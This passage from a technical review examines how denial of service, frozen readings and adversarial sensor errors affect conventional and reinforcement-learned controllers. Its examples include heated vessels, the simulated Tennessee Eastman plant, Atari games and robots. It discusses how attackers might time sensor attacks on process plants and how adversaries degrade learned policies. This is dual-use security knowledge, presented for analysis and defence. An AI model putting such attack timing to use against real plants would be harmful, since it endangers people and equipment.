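Another line of theory limits the total duration of interruptions instead of the number of missing updates. *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (De Persis and Tesi, 2013) studies linear plants with a conventional controller, whose command is proportional to the measured state. Denial of service is the security term for blocking communication. As in the model above, the actuator holds its last command during an interruption.

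They again use an energy-like function V. While updates arrive, V shrinks at a rate of at least ω₁. During an interruption, it grows at a rate of at most ω₂. If the interruptions up to time t add up to a duration D, then

V(t) ≤ V(0) exp(−ω₁(t − D) + ω₂D).

V returns to zero if the long-run share of time without updates stays below ω₁/(ω₁ + ω₂). De Persis and Tesi express this by requiring D ≤ κ + t/T, where D is the total time without updates up to time t. This limits the long-run share to 1/T, while the constant κ allows an occasional long interruption.

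If the actuator in the invented runaway plant returns to the resting command whenever updates stop, then with g = 5 a displacement shrinks four times as fast under control (time constant 150 s) as it grows without control (600 s). The plant therefore still returns to rest if updates are missing less than 80% of the time. With g = 10, this limit rises to 90%. De Persis and Tesi show that a fast enough controller can tolerate any chosen share of missing updates below 100%, though it may overshoot more and need more frequent updates. A higher gain also makes each false reading push the plant harder, so a design that tolerates many missing readings may handle false ones badly.

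A stable plant can still exceed its limits. A one-hour interruption is 0.6% of a week, far below the 80% share, but a displacement in the runaway plant grows 400-fold in that hour. Even 0.01 °C becomes 4 °C, past the 3 °C limit. The stability condition would still hold, because the plant can eventually return to rest with any finite κ. For safety, the size of κ matters more than the long-run share.

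The number of interruptions matters as well, because the controller can only send updates at certain times. After communication returns, the plant may have to wait up to one update interval, Δ, for the next command. De Persis and Tesi (2015), in *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service*, therefore limit both how long and how often interruptions occur. Feng and Tesi (2016), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, summarise the resulting condition as

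1/T + Δ/τ_D < ω₁/(ω₁ + ω₂),

where τ_D is the long-run average time from the start of one interruption to the start of the next. The second term on the left is the share of time lost in waiting for the next update.

Many short interruptions can be worse than one long interruption of the same total duration. If updates come every ten seconds, a single one-minute interruption blocks about six of them. Sixty one-second interruptions could block sixty updates if each coincided with one, leaving the plant without a new command for ten minutes. Haroon and colleagues hold the number of blocked updates constant instead of the total duration, so their findings don't contradict this.

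These conditions can be much stricter than necessary. Feng and Tesi's example is an unstable plant with two variables and an update every 0.1 s. The theory guarantees stability only if the left-hand side is below 0.032, but in simulation the same controller kept the plant stable with up to about 40% of transmissions failing.

Feng and Tesi also designed a controller that runs a model of the plant. When readings stop, the controller uses the model's predicted state, and each new reading resets the model. They assume that commands still reach the actuator when readings go missing. The right-hand side of the condition then rises to 1. No controller can guarantee more, because at 1 some permitted pattern would block every reading. In a 50-second simulation with about 80% of the readings missing, this controller kept the plant close to rest, while the ordinary one lost control.

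The prediction depends on an accurate model, and its error grows between readings, especially in an unstable plant. It also does not protect against false readings, because the model resets to whatever value arrives.

The same paper limits the longest gap between successful readings, a figure that engineers can compare directly with a plant's time to limit. The gap is at most

Δ + (κ + ηΔ) / (1 − 1/T − Δ/τ_D),

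where η allows for a temporary cluster of interruptions. Suppose readings come every 10 s, interruptions take up half the time and begin every 100 s on average, κ is 60 s and η is 1. The longest possible gap is then 185 s. In the runaway plant, a displacement grows by 36% in that time if the command stays at its resting value.

Some nonlinear plants need a further restriction because, without control, their state grows to infinity in finite time (*On Resilient Control of Nonlinear Systems under Denial-of-Service*, 2014). A new command must arrive before then, however rare the interruptions are. De Persis and Tesi (2016), in *Networked control of nonlinear systems under Denial-of-Service*, use input-to-state stability to calculate the largest share of time that such a plant can go without feedback. *Data-driven control of network systems* (2025) applies the limits on frequency and duration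 to discrete-time controllers designed from recorded data. That method is closer to machine learning, but it is not reinforcement learning.

### Slow plants under learned control

The learned controllers in these tests balanced or flew machines that crash within seconds, while the process-plant results come from conventional controllers. A limited search found no published test that varied how long readings were false or missing under a learned controller of a slow plant. Building heating would suit such a test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Temperature Control in Buildings and Adversarial Attacks* (2021), a thesis from KTH in Stockholm, is a good starting point for a wider search.

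Some of the evidence from conventional controllers should carry over to learned ones when readings freeze. A policy without memory keeps repeating its last command, so the plant responds the same way whether an engineer or a training program produced the policy. The times in the first table apply to any such policy that was holding the plant at rest. The Tennessee Eastman times are less transferable because the PI controllers kept adjusting their commands while the pressure reading was frozen. A recurrent neural network may do the same, and its designers would have to run it with a frozen input to find out in which direction its commands move.

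## Why can the same perturbation do more harm during a transient or setpoint change?

The plants in the previous section's first table were at steady state when their readings froze. Real plants are often changing, because operators raise the production rate, a batch moves to its next temperature, or the feed changes. A false reading can do more harm during such a transient because the plant is closer to a limit, a frozen reading goes out of date faster, or the plant or the policy responds differently away from its usual operating point.

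The vessel figures are again calculated. The main experimental evidence comes from conventional PI controllers, and some simulated reactor studies add evidence about learned controllers.

### Less room for the same deviation

In a linear loop, a false reading causes the same deviation whenever it occurs, because the formula for the deviation contains neither the setpoint nor the plant's current state. A sensor error that warms the vessel by 2 °C at steady state also warms it by 2 °C during a setpoint change. The timing only changes the temperature that the 2 °C is added to.

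Suppose the heated vessel is at 50 °C and an operator raises the setpoint to 60 °C. The controller raises the heater power by 6.4 kW per minute for each degree the reading is below the setpoint, and cuts it by 12 kW for each degree the reading rises. This loop has a damping ratio ζ of 0.5. After a step in the setpoint, it overshoots by a fraction

exp(−πζ / √(1 − ζ²)) = 0.163

of the step. The water therefore peaks at 61.6 °C about nine minutes after the change, before it settles at 60 °C. At the peak, the margin to the 63 °C limit is 1.4 °C instead of 3 °C.

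At steady state, a deviation of 2 °C brings the water to 62 °C, which is still safe. If the same deviation peaks at the same time as the overshoot, the water reaches 63.6 °C. The margin stays below 2 °C for nearly five minutes.

A constant sensor error can cause this problem without being timed to the setpoint change. If a thermometer always reads 1.5 °C too low, the water holds steady at 51.5 °C before the change and settles at 61.5 °C after it. Both temperatures are safe, but the water peaks at 63.1 °C before it settles. Testing the biased thermometer at each setpoint separately would miss this peak.

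The loss of margin depends strongly on damping. For the same ten-degree step:

| Damping ratio | Peak temperature | Margin at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 62.5 °C | 0.5 °C |
| 0.5 | 61.6 °C | 1.4 °C |
| 0.6 | 60.9 °C | 2.1 °C |
| 0.7 | 60.5 °C | 2.5 °C |

The overshoot is also proportional to the size of the step, so a five-degree step loses half as much margin.

A deviation takes time to develop. If the thermometer in this loop suddenly starts to read 1.6 °C too low, the deviation in water temperature peaks at 2 °C about seven minutes later. A fault that starts while the plant is steady can therefore have its largest effect during a setpoint change that begins later.

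Timing leaves the deviation unchanged except when the heater's limit comes into play. About four minutes into the warm-up, the heater is running at 228 of its 240 kW, so a falsely low reading can add only 12 kW, compared with 80 kW at rest. The transient therefore weakens the error's immediate effect, although an integral term may store part of the error for later.

### Frozen readings in a moving plant

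Unlike the fixed-size error discussed above, the error of a frozen reading grows as the plant's state changes. If the water is warming by 0.5 °C per minute, the reading is 2 °C too low after four minutes. At a steady temperature, it would still be almost exactly right.

The command is also out of date. Suppose the thermometer's reading freezes at 58 °C while the vessel is warming up under the proportional policy with g = 5. The policy keeps supplying 200 kW, which would eventually bring the water to 70 °C. The water reaches 62 °C after four minutes and crosses the limit after 5.4 minutes. With correct readings, the policy would have reduced the power and brought the water to 60 °C without overshooting.

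During a setpoint change, the plant usually starts far from rest and the held command does not suit the resting state, both of which are disadvantages in the analysis by Haroon and colleagues.

Even in a plant at rest, the value at which a reading freezes matters if the controller has an integral term. The thermometer stuck at 59.9 °C in the previous section led to overheating after about 21 minutes. If the water had drifted to 59.5 °C when the reading froze, the controller would have added power five times as fast, and the vessel would have reached the limit after 8.5 minutes. A plant whose variables stray further from their setpoints therefore has less time after a freeze before it reaches a limit.

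### The Tennessee Eastman plant with and without a disturbance

Krotofil, Cárdenas and colleagues (2014), in *CPS*, measured how much the state of the plant matters by returning to the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant under PI control and freezing one sensor reading at a time. Most of their tests included a random variation in the reactor feed, which the controllers normally absorb but which makes the readings fluctuate. The original simulation gave identical results on every run, so the researchers changed its random numbers between runs and averaged each result over 50 runs.

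For comparison, each reading was frozen at its lowest or highest value during the run, which could be identified only in hindsight. Among the freezes that led to a shutdown, the average time to shutdown ranged from about 40 minutes to 22 hours. For two of the 14 sensors tested, no frozen reading made the plant unsafe.

The researchers then removed the feed disturbance, which kept the plant close to its steady state. In one loop, a frozen reading could no longer make the plant unsafe, and in three others, the time to shutdown more than doubled. The paper reports no comparable change for the remaining eight loops in which a freeze could cause a shutdown.

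The result for the first loop is weaker evidence than the doubled times in the other three loops. Even with the disturbance, only five freezes in the first loop had shut the plant down, after 22 hours on average. The paper does not report the new times for the other three loops or the statistical uncertainty.

Krotofil and colleagues note that readings at steady state stay close to their setpoints, so the frozen values were less extreme. The vessel with the integrating controller shows why less extreme values should lengthen the time to reach a limit. Another of their tests, in which readings were sampled less often, supports this explanation. Noise had fewer chances to produce an outlier, so the frozen values were again less extreme. The time to shutdown grew by up to three hours, although the sampling rate did not change the physical disturbance.

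The comparison with and without the disturbance mixes several effects. A disturbed plant is sometimes closer to its limits, and it needs continuing correction, which a loop with a frozen reading cannot supply properly. The study did not separate these effects from the size of the frozen error, and it did not vary the time between a setpoint change and a freeze. It therefore supports the broader claim that a disturbed plant has less time before it reaches a limit, but it does not measure the danger of a setpoint change.

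The paper treats the choice of moment as an optimal stopping problem. An attacker watching the readings must act or wait without knowing whether a more harmful moment will follow, and waiting increases the chance of discovery. *Vulnerabilities of cyber-physical systems to stale data* (2014), by the same group, extends the question to blocked controller outputs and describes outcomes ranging from a limited effect to an unsafe state.

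Krotofil and colleagues conclude that plant owners can use such simulations to decide which measurements need protection and to estimate how long a response team has before a shutdown. These times hold only for the control scheme tested, so a plant with different controllers needs its own analysis. They also conclude that an attacker who doesn't know the plant's current state will probably cause a nuisance rather than a real disruption. To learn more, the attacker may have to disturb the plant briefly and watch its reaction, which a monitoring system that models the process could detect.

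### Operating points where the loop responds differently

A setpoint change can also move a plant into a region where the same command has a different effect. The vessel's plant gain is 1, in the units used earlier: one unit of command eventually warms the water by one degree. For a general plant gain K and a proportional policy of strength g, a permanent sensor error moves the plant by

gK / (1 + gK)

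times the error, in the opposite direction. With g = 5 and K = 1, this is the familiar 0.83. If K falls to 0.2, the plant moves by only half the error, so a change of operating point can also reduce the harm. If K reverses to −0.1, the plant moves by the full error, now in the same direction as the error. At −0.2 the policy's corrections cancel the plant's own tendency to settle, and below that value the plant runs away even with correct readings.

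The gain can realistically reverse in a reactor that turns substance A into product B, which then turns into waste C. Warming the reactor yields more B at first, but with further warming the second reaction consumes B faster than the first supplies it. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) tested a fixed PID controller and a learned policy on a simulation of such a reactor. In the learned policy, a neural network adjusts the PID settings as the plant's state changes. The network had trained on concentrations of B between 0.1 and 0.8 mol/m³.

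When the setpoint rose from 0.45 to 0.88 mol/m³, both the fixed controller and the neural network became unstable, although their readings contained only ordinary measurement noise. Both kept their gain large and positive near the maximum concentration, where they should have reduced it and possibly reversed its sign. After further training that included this region, the network lowered its gain and the loop became stable. The final scores were −6.8 for the fixed controller, −4.0 for the original network and −2.1 for the retrained network, where values closer to zero are better.

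The experiment included no false readings, but the mechanism suggests how one could become dangerous near such a maximum. Suppose a similar reactor can produce at most 0.90 mol/m³ of B, a controller with an integral term adjusts the coolant temperature, and the sensor reads 0.05 mol/m³ too low. At a setpoint of 0.60, the true concentration settles at 0.65. With the same error at a setpoint of 0.88, the reading would match the setpoint only if the true concentration were 0.93, which the reactor cannot reach. The controller keeps warming the reactor past the maximum, then responds to the falling concentration by warming it further, until the coolant reaches its highest permitted temperature.

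Learned policies have a further weakness because their response at a given setpoint depends on their training. Bloor and colleagues also tested a plain neural network without the PID part, and it tracked poorly at a setpoint of 0.075 mol/m³, just below its training range. In a test that included this setpoint and two inside the range, it scored −2.1, compared with −1.8 for a fixed PID controller and −1.3 for the combined design.

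A policy can also control poorly at setpoints it was trained on. *PC-Gym* (2024), a collection of simulated process-control tasks, compares three learned policies on a reactor whose setpoint changes twice in 25 minutes. Policies trained with SAC and a related method, DDPG, followed the changes closely, but the PPO policy settled away from the target at two of the three setpoints. If an offset like this is towards a limit, it leaves less margin even before any reading becomes false. During the transitions, the SAC policy changed its commands more aggressively than the DDPG policy. Two policies that hold the same setpoint well can therefore behave differently while the plant is moving, and a test at steady state would not show which reacts more strongly to a false reading.

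*Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning* (2023) reports that standard methods can struggle even with seemingly simple setpoint problems. Its experiments used a real system of connected tanks and a simulated pH control process. Plant gain varies in pH control because a small dose of acid can shift the pH sharply near neutral but hardly at all in a strong buffer. The paper's training method starts from an existing feedback controller, which helps the learning program explore a wider range of conditions.

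### Transients that help

A transient can also move the plant away from danger. If the operator lowers the vessel's setpoint from 60 to 50 °C, the margin to the upper limit grows from 3 to 13 °C. If the thermometer reading then freezes at 52 °C, the proportional policy keeps the heater at 80 kW and the water cools towards 40 °C. This may ruin the product, but the temperature moves further from the vessel's only safety limit. A frozen reading tends to prolong the current movement, so the direction of the setpoint change determines which limit is at risk.

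Continuing a setpoint change can be safe even when the readings are unreliable. *A Data-Driven Approach To Preserve Safety and Reference Tracking* (2024) describes a supervisor for a simulated reactor under network attack. The supervisor predicts the range of states the reactor could reach and suspends the setpoint change if that range becomes unsafe. In one simulated attack, the predicted states stayed within the safety limits and the planned commands were moving the reactor closer to its target, so the supervisor let the commands continue.

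A transient can also expose a false reading. A thermometer stuck at 60.0 °C looks plausible when the vessel's temperature is steady, except that the reading has no noise. If the setpoint then rises and the heater runs at high power for several minutes, a reading that stays at 60.0 °C is obviously wrong. *Time Constant* (2024) uses transient behavior to identify actuators. It records how a process changes before it settles and compares later commands and readings with that record.

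Dai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Ongoing Sensor Attacks in Industrial Control System via Setpoint Modification*, tested setpoint changes as a way to detect false readings on the Tennessee Eastman plant under PI control. Every hour, they made small random changes to the reactor-level setpoint, about as large as the level's normal fluctuations, and they trained neural networks on how the readings usually follow these changes. If someone replaces the current readings with ones recorded hours earlier, a constant setpoint hides the substitution because the old and current readings look much the same. If the setpoint has changed since the recording, the old readings follow the earlier setpoint instead of the current one, which can reveal the substitution.

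A score of 50 means that a detector is guessing, and 100 means that it separates attacks from normal operation perfectly. For replayed readings, one detector's score rose from 87 to 98, and the average time to the first alarm fell from 5.7 to 1.4 hours. For blocked readings, which the controller replaced with the sensor's past average, the score rose only from 92.5 to 93.1 and the alarm came no sooner, probably because a perfectly constant reading already looks unusual.

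The benefit was less consistent when Dai and colleagues varied seven setpoints at once and falsified different sensors. The average score over 15 attacks rose from 63 to 69, but the score fell for four of the attacks. Some of the alarms would come too late to help, since a few freezes in the 2014 study shut the plant down in under two hours.

A large setpoint change can hide a sensor fault. At rest, a thermometer drift of 0.2 °C per minute is soon noticeable because the reading is otherwise steady. During the warm-up from 50 to 60 °C, the water warms by up to 2.2 °C per minute, so the same drift looks like slightly faster or slower heating. A monitor that only checks whether the reading approaches the setpoint would probably miss the drift. Comparing the warming rate with the heater power gives a better chance of detecting it, but requires an accurate model of the vessel.

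### Evidence for learned policies

A search found no published test that used a deep reinforcement learning controller and varied when a false reading begins relative to a setpoint change. The claim that transients are more dangerous for learned policies therefore rests on the mechanisms above and on evidence from conventional controllers.

Some of these mechanisms do not depend on the controller's design. An overshoot reduces the margin under any policy, and a frozen reading goes out of date as fast as the plant changes. The size of the resulting deviation is less certain, because a trained network may respond more strongly or more weakly during a transient than at rest. The reactor experiments show that learned controllers can fail at unfamiliar setpoints, but they don't show how much harm a false reading would add.

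Common test designs help explain the gap. *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (2021) assumes that the plant has settled before the false readings begin, and describes this as a common assumption in research on control system security. Studies of learned policies often perturb the readings throughout a run instead. Fan and colleagues, for example, search for a new perturbation at every control step, so their design does not compare different starting times.

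The closest result for a learned controller comes from Haroon and colleagues, who simulated a self-timed neural network balancing a pole on a cart. In one run, interference blocked the updates continuously and the pole passed its limit after 0.64 s. In another, the pole first drifted for about 0.24 s under the working controller, and 0.32 s of blocking was then enough to make it pass the limit. This fits the expectation that a displaced plant tolerates less interruption. But the comparison rests on two single runs, which may have differed in the held command as well as in the pole's angle. All the runs also started near the upright position and kept the same target.

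## How does the per-step view of game-playing studies differ from the plant view?

Many early experiments on false observations in reinforcement learned control used video games. They borrowed a method from image recognition, where researchers alter a picture too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a neural network misclassify it. In image recognition, each picture is a separate test, so an error on one doesn't affect the next.

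This origin has given the game studies a reputation for looking at one step at a time, but "per-step" can mean three things. A study may limit the size of the error at each step without limiting how many steps have false readings. It may choose each error for its immediate effect, without planning ahead. It may count an error as successful as soon as it changes the policy's action. Some studies do only one of these.

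The differences matter for the heated vessel. A constant error of 1 °C and a 1 °C error that alternates in sign satisfy the same per-step bound and distort every command by the same amount, but in the earlier calculation the constant error moved the water temperature about 19 times as far.

### Three studies of Atari games

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used three training methods to train policies to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each policy received the last four screen images, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels with a brightness between 0 and 1. They altered this input at every step, based on how strongly the network's output responded to each pixel. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, which is too small a change for an ordinary 8-bit image to store, cut the score by half or more.

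The effect also depended on what the bound limited. When Huang and colleagues limited the sum of all the changes instead of the change to each pixel, the same nominal limit let them turn about 28 of the 28,224 input values from black to white. These errors generally did the most damage. In one Pong example, the changed pixels formed a fake ball below the real one. A per-step bound is therefore hard to interpret unless the study says how it measures the size of an error.

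Huang and colleagues bounded the error at each step and calculated it from the current input alone. But they measured the damage by the total score over a whole game, so their measure of damage is not per-step.

Within months, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) examined how often to perturb the frames. It used Pong and a single training method, again with changes of at most 0.001. Altering every tenth frame and leaving the others correct did little harm. Calculating a new alteration at every tenth frame and applying it until the next one did as much harm as recalculating it at every frame. The harm therefore depended much more on the share of false frames than on how often the alteration was calculated.

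In another test, Kos and Song altered frames only when the agent was close to scoring. This did far more harm than altering every tenth frame, although it affected a similar number of frames per game (about 120, compared with 125). In a linear plant, by contrast, if every tenth reading of the vessel's thermometer is 1 °C too low, the water averages 0.083 °C too warm, a tenth of the effect of a permanent error, and it makes no difference which readings are false. Timing matters in a plant when the margin or the plant's response changes, as during a setpoint change.

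Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the work on timing to five games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Chopper Command. They limited the number of steps they perturbed as well as the size of each perturbation. On average, perturbing the quarter of steps where the choice of action mattered most reduced the score as much as perturbing every step.

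Lin and colleagues also argue against judging such errors by whether they change the action. A wrong label is a failure for an image classifier, but a wrong move in a game may not reduce the agent's reward. They therefore measure success by how much reward the agent loses.

In a second experiment in the same paper, a video-prediction network forecast the screen images that would follow different sequences of moves, and the researchers used these forecasts to steer the agent towards a chosen game state. In three of the five games, this worked more than 70% of the time for targets less than 40 steps away. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the forecasts were less accurate. Game researchers were therefore studying whole sequences of errors, and the limits of predicting their effects, as early as 2017.

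### Adversaries that plan ahead

Later theory made planning ahead part of the problem's definition. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, in which the present state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* adds an adversary that replaces the true state s with a false one, ŝ, from a permitted set B(s). The paper calls the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. For a fixed policy π, the lowest expected return V(s) that the adversary can cause satisfies

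V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)].

The policy chooses its action a from the false state ŝ, but the plant moves from the true state s to the next state s′ with probability p. R is the immediate reward. The set B(s) limits the error at each step, while the term γV(s′) accounts for everything that happens later. A small error can therefore do the most damage through its effects many steps later, even if it doesn't reduce the immediate reward.

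The paper also bounds the total damage. The loss of return is at most

2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max D,

where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute value and D is the largest change that a permitted error can make to the policy's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. For γ = 0.99, the factor in front of R_max is about 19,800. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the return can never exceed 100, so the bound says something useful only when D is below about 0.005. For a policy without randomness, D is 1 as soon as any permitted error changes the command at all, however slightly.

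The bound also leaves out the plant's dynamics, because its formula does not contain p. It gives the same value for a vessel that settles and a reactor that runs away if the policy, the reward limits and the discount factor are the same. The equation for V does contain p, so its solution can differ between the two plants, but it must be solved separately for each one.

In the paper's analysis, the adversary follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current true state. The error in a frozen reading depends on when the reading stopped updating, so frozen readings do not fit this assumption unless the state also includes the stored reading. A limit on the total number of false readings does not fit either, unless the state also includes the number still allowed.

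*Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) treats the adversary's task as its own Markov decision process. The adversary's action is the false state it shows the policy, again within a per-step bound, and its reward can express different kinds of harm. If the aim is to lower the agent's return, the adversary's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. For control systems, Russo and Proutiere mention oscillations and wasted energy as other possible aims.

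The study describes the earlier gradient-based methods as first-order approximations because they do not consider all the trajectories that could follow. Its experiments covered Pong, balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car out of a valley and landing a spacecraft. The planned perturbations did more harm than those from the earlier methods. The 2017 papers also used Pong, so the choice of a game does not determine whether an analysis accounts for future trajectories.

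Another approach is to learn a model of how the system moves and use it to predict the effect of an error. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* did this in simulation for a pole on a cart, a fish, a walker and a humanoid. It reports that model-based perturbations were much more effective than those calculated without a model, both at reducing performance and at driving the agents into unsafe states. Judging perturbations by whether they lead to unsafe states is close to the plant view.

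Choosing sensor errors by looking a few steps ahead does not always make them more harmful. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) reports a small test on simulated robots that used a learned model to choose errors by predicting three steps ahead. These errors did about as much harm as errors chosen only to change the current action as much as possible. However, the policies tested had already been trained to resist perturbations, and the paper says that a better-tuned model might do more harm. Three steps may also be too short. For the heated vessel, three readings cover 30 seconds, a twentieth of its time constant.

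How much harm a given per-step bound allows can vary enormously. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) reports results for a simulated one-legged robot whose policy had trained against an adversary. With the same limit on every error, the average return changed as follows:

| Errors in the readings | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,291 | – |
| Random | 3,165 | 4% |
| From a first learned adversary | 1,772 | 46% |
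| From a second learned adversary | 1,232 | 63% |

Both adversaries were trained with reinforcement learning to reduce the return over a whole run. The returns varied widely between runs, and a trained adversary was not always more harmful. On a two-legged walker, the first adversary reduced the agent's return by only 5%, compared with 16% for a method without a trained adversary. A poorly trained adversary can therefore make a policy look safer than it is.

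Even a calculation that looks ahead has a limited horizon if it discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 700 steps away counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one. In the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, which takes a reading every 36 seconds, 700 steps last seven hours, about as long as some false readings took to cause a shutdown. The return calculated at the start of such a fault would therefore give the shutdown almost no weight. Someone applying these methods to a slow plant would need a discount factor much closer to 1 or an undiscounted measure of harm.

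Game research therefore does take time into account, but it differs from process control research in how it limits sensor errors, how it measures harm and which systems it tests. Many reinforcement learning studies permit a small error at every step of a run, whereas the studies of missing readings in industrial control limit how long or how often the readings fail. Game studies measure harm in points, but a plant operator needs to know how close the plant came to its limits. Most of the learned policies in these experiments controlled a game or a fast simulated robot.

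### Pong and the heated vessel

The two test systems differ in several ways that affect how an error develops:

| | Pong | Heated vessel, g = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible commands | up, down or stay | any power from 0 to 240 kW |
| Immediate effect of a small false reading | no change, or a different move | a proportional change in power |
| When the harm appears | when the ball reaches the paddle | gradually, from the first false reading |
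| Recovery | later moves can bring the paddle back in time | half the deviation has gone after 66 s |
| Measure of harm | points lost | peak deviation, time beyond the limit, recovery time |

In Pong, a small input error either leaves the move unchanged or replaces it with a different one. Kos and Song plotted which move their network chose as they altered a single frame. The regions for different moves formed a patchwork, so a tiny further alteration could reverse the paddle's direction. A continuous command can instead change by a small amount, although a small error can still change it a lot if the policy's output varies steeply with its input.

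The Pong example from Lin and colleagues shows that a mistake in a game can have a delayed effect or none at all. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far from the paddle, left the agent time to recover and did not affect the score. A perturbation at step 84, when the ball was approaching, made the paddle move down instead of up, and the agent missed the ball some time after the wrong command.

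The paddle resembles an accumulating plant because a wrong move displaces it until another move brings it back. Suppose, in a simplified version of the game, that the ball will arrive in 40 frames and the paddle needs 10 frames to reach it. Each wrong move uses two frames, one for the move and one to undo it. The agent can therefore make 15 wrong moves and still hit the ball, but only one if the ball arrives in 12 frames. This is the same kind of calculation as a plant's time to limit, with the ball's arrival as the deadline.

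The systems also differ after a failure. When a player loses a point in Pong, a new ball appears and play continues, so the bad position does not carry over, although the lost point still counts. Full games end at 21 points, which limits the score to between −21 and +21. A process plant does not reset after a failure, and crossing a limit may shut it down or damage it.

A pendulum without control updates can fall in less time than many errors in Pong take to lose a point, so speed alone does not distinguish plants from games. A conclusion drawn from the slow vessel may therefore not hold for a pendulum, although both are physical systems.

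### Changed actions and a battery

The difference between changing an action and causing harm is especially clear in a study of energy storage. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) trained policies to charge and discharge one simulated building's battery for demand response, the shifting and smoothing of the building's use of grid electricity. The simulation used recorded weather and consumption data, and one run covered a year.

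Each result is a ratio to the same building without the learned controller, so 0.88 for electricity means 12% less consumption. Ramping measures how abruptly demand changes from one step to the next. One policy, which chose among 20 levels of charging and discharging, gave these results:

| Errors in the readings | Electricity | Daily peaks | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
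| Untargeted, first method | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Untargeted, second method | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Aimed at the worst action | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |

The untargeted errors only had to make the policy choose a different action, and they did so at about 99% of the steps. By that measure, the controller would have failed almost completely, but electricity use rose by only 3 to 6%. Errors aimed at the worst available action, which a second trained policy selected, raised electricity use to 3.7 times its normal value.

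Broda-Milian and colleagues explain the small effect of the untargeted errors by noting that many of the new actions were close to the original ones, which is simpler than assuming that the battery absorbed the errors. Charging slightly faster than intended counts as a changed action, but the command error is already small before the battery can dampen it. The targeted errors were also about ten times as large and changed the temperature readings by several degrees at each step, so the choice of target cannot explain the whole difference in their effects.

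A second test in the paper is more informative because it kept the battery and the size limit the same and changed only the aim of the errors. One version pushed the command away from its original value in either direction. The other tried to turn charging into discharging, or the reverse. Switching from the first version to the second raised the share of reversed decisions from 27% to 95.7% for a policy with continuous commands, and the electricity ratio from 1.02 to 1.24. For the policy with 20 levels, reversals rose from 4.2% to 26.1% and the ratio from 0.89 to 0.96. Aiming to reverse decisions therefore increased consumption by about 22% for the continuous policy and 8% for the 20-level policy.

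The type of command also mattered. When Broda-Milian and colleagues trained the same algorithm with discrete and with continuous actions, the harm was about three quarters lower with discrete actions. A small change in the readings may not be enough to move a discrete policy to another level, whereas any such change can shift a continuous command.

None of these tests varied the battery, so they cannot show how much of the outcome comes from the plant. Storage probably helps somewhat, because if a battery charges too much in one hour and too little in the next, the errors in its stored energy partly cancel, as alternating errors do in the vessel. The table fits this explanation, since the untargeted errors raised ramping by 17 to 22%, far more than they raised total consumption. Ramping counts abrupt changes in demand even when they cancel in the yearly total. But small command errors could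 produce the same pattern. Feeding the same sequence of wrong commands into batteries of different capacities would separate the two explanations.

### Return and physical harm

Studies of simulated machines can still measure harm the way game-playing studies do. Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024), in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, tested five training methods on five simulated moving bodies, including a hopper and a four-legged "ant". They averaged 100 runs for each of six random seeds, which is thorough by the field's standards. But they measured harm as the percentage change in reward, which does not show whether a robot only slowed down or fell over.

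In the vessel example, the total reward can hide a safety violation. The squared-distance reward from the first section penalizes 16 minutes at 61 °C as much as one minute at 64 °C, but only the second case crosses the safety limit of 63 °C. Peak deviation and time beyond the limit both distinguish the two cases. Recovery time adds information that neither measure provides, because a plant that stays near its limit long after the readings are correct again has little room for the next disturbance.

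Recent work on learned controllers examines whole trajectories more closely, though not always with physical measures. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, observe that perturbations "compound over time", so the same size of error may be harmless in one state and disastrous in another. Their example is an agent crossing a narrow bridge. On open ground it can lose almost all its information and still recover later, but on the bridge the same loss makes the crossing practically impossible.

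They therefore set the size of the error separately for each state during training. If Q₀ is the best return achievable without errors and Q₁ the best achievable under the worst permitted errors, then the return that remains achievable must be at least

Q₁ + α (Q₀ − Q₁),

where α lies between 0 and 1. With Q₀ = 100, Q₁ = 20 and α = 0.6, for instance, a return of at least 68 has to remain possible. This replaces a fixed per-step bound with one that depends on the agent's prospects. In practice, a neural network estimates these returns for a reference policy, so the condition holds only approximately.

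Schott and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated running robot, the "half cheetah". Policies trained with one fixed error size coped well with that size but poorly with much smaller or larger ones. Training with α = 0.6 gave higher returns across the range of errors tested, and without errors. The evidence comes from one type of robot and three training seeds. The score was again the return over a run, so the results do not show whether the robot's joints or body stayed within any physical limit.

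Fan and colleagues, whose closed-loop model appeared in the first section, come closer to the plant view. They tested policies trained to respect safety limits while driving simulated cars and drones. They measured the return, the number and share of steps on which a vehicle broke a limit, and how often a run ended early. They bounded each error and chose it to affect the predicted next state, so they planned errors only one step ahead even though they scored the whole run.

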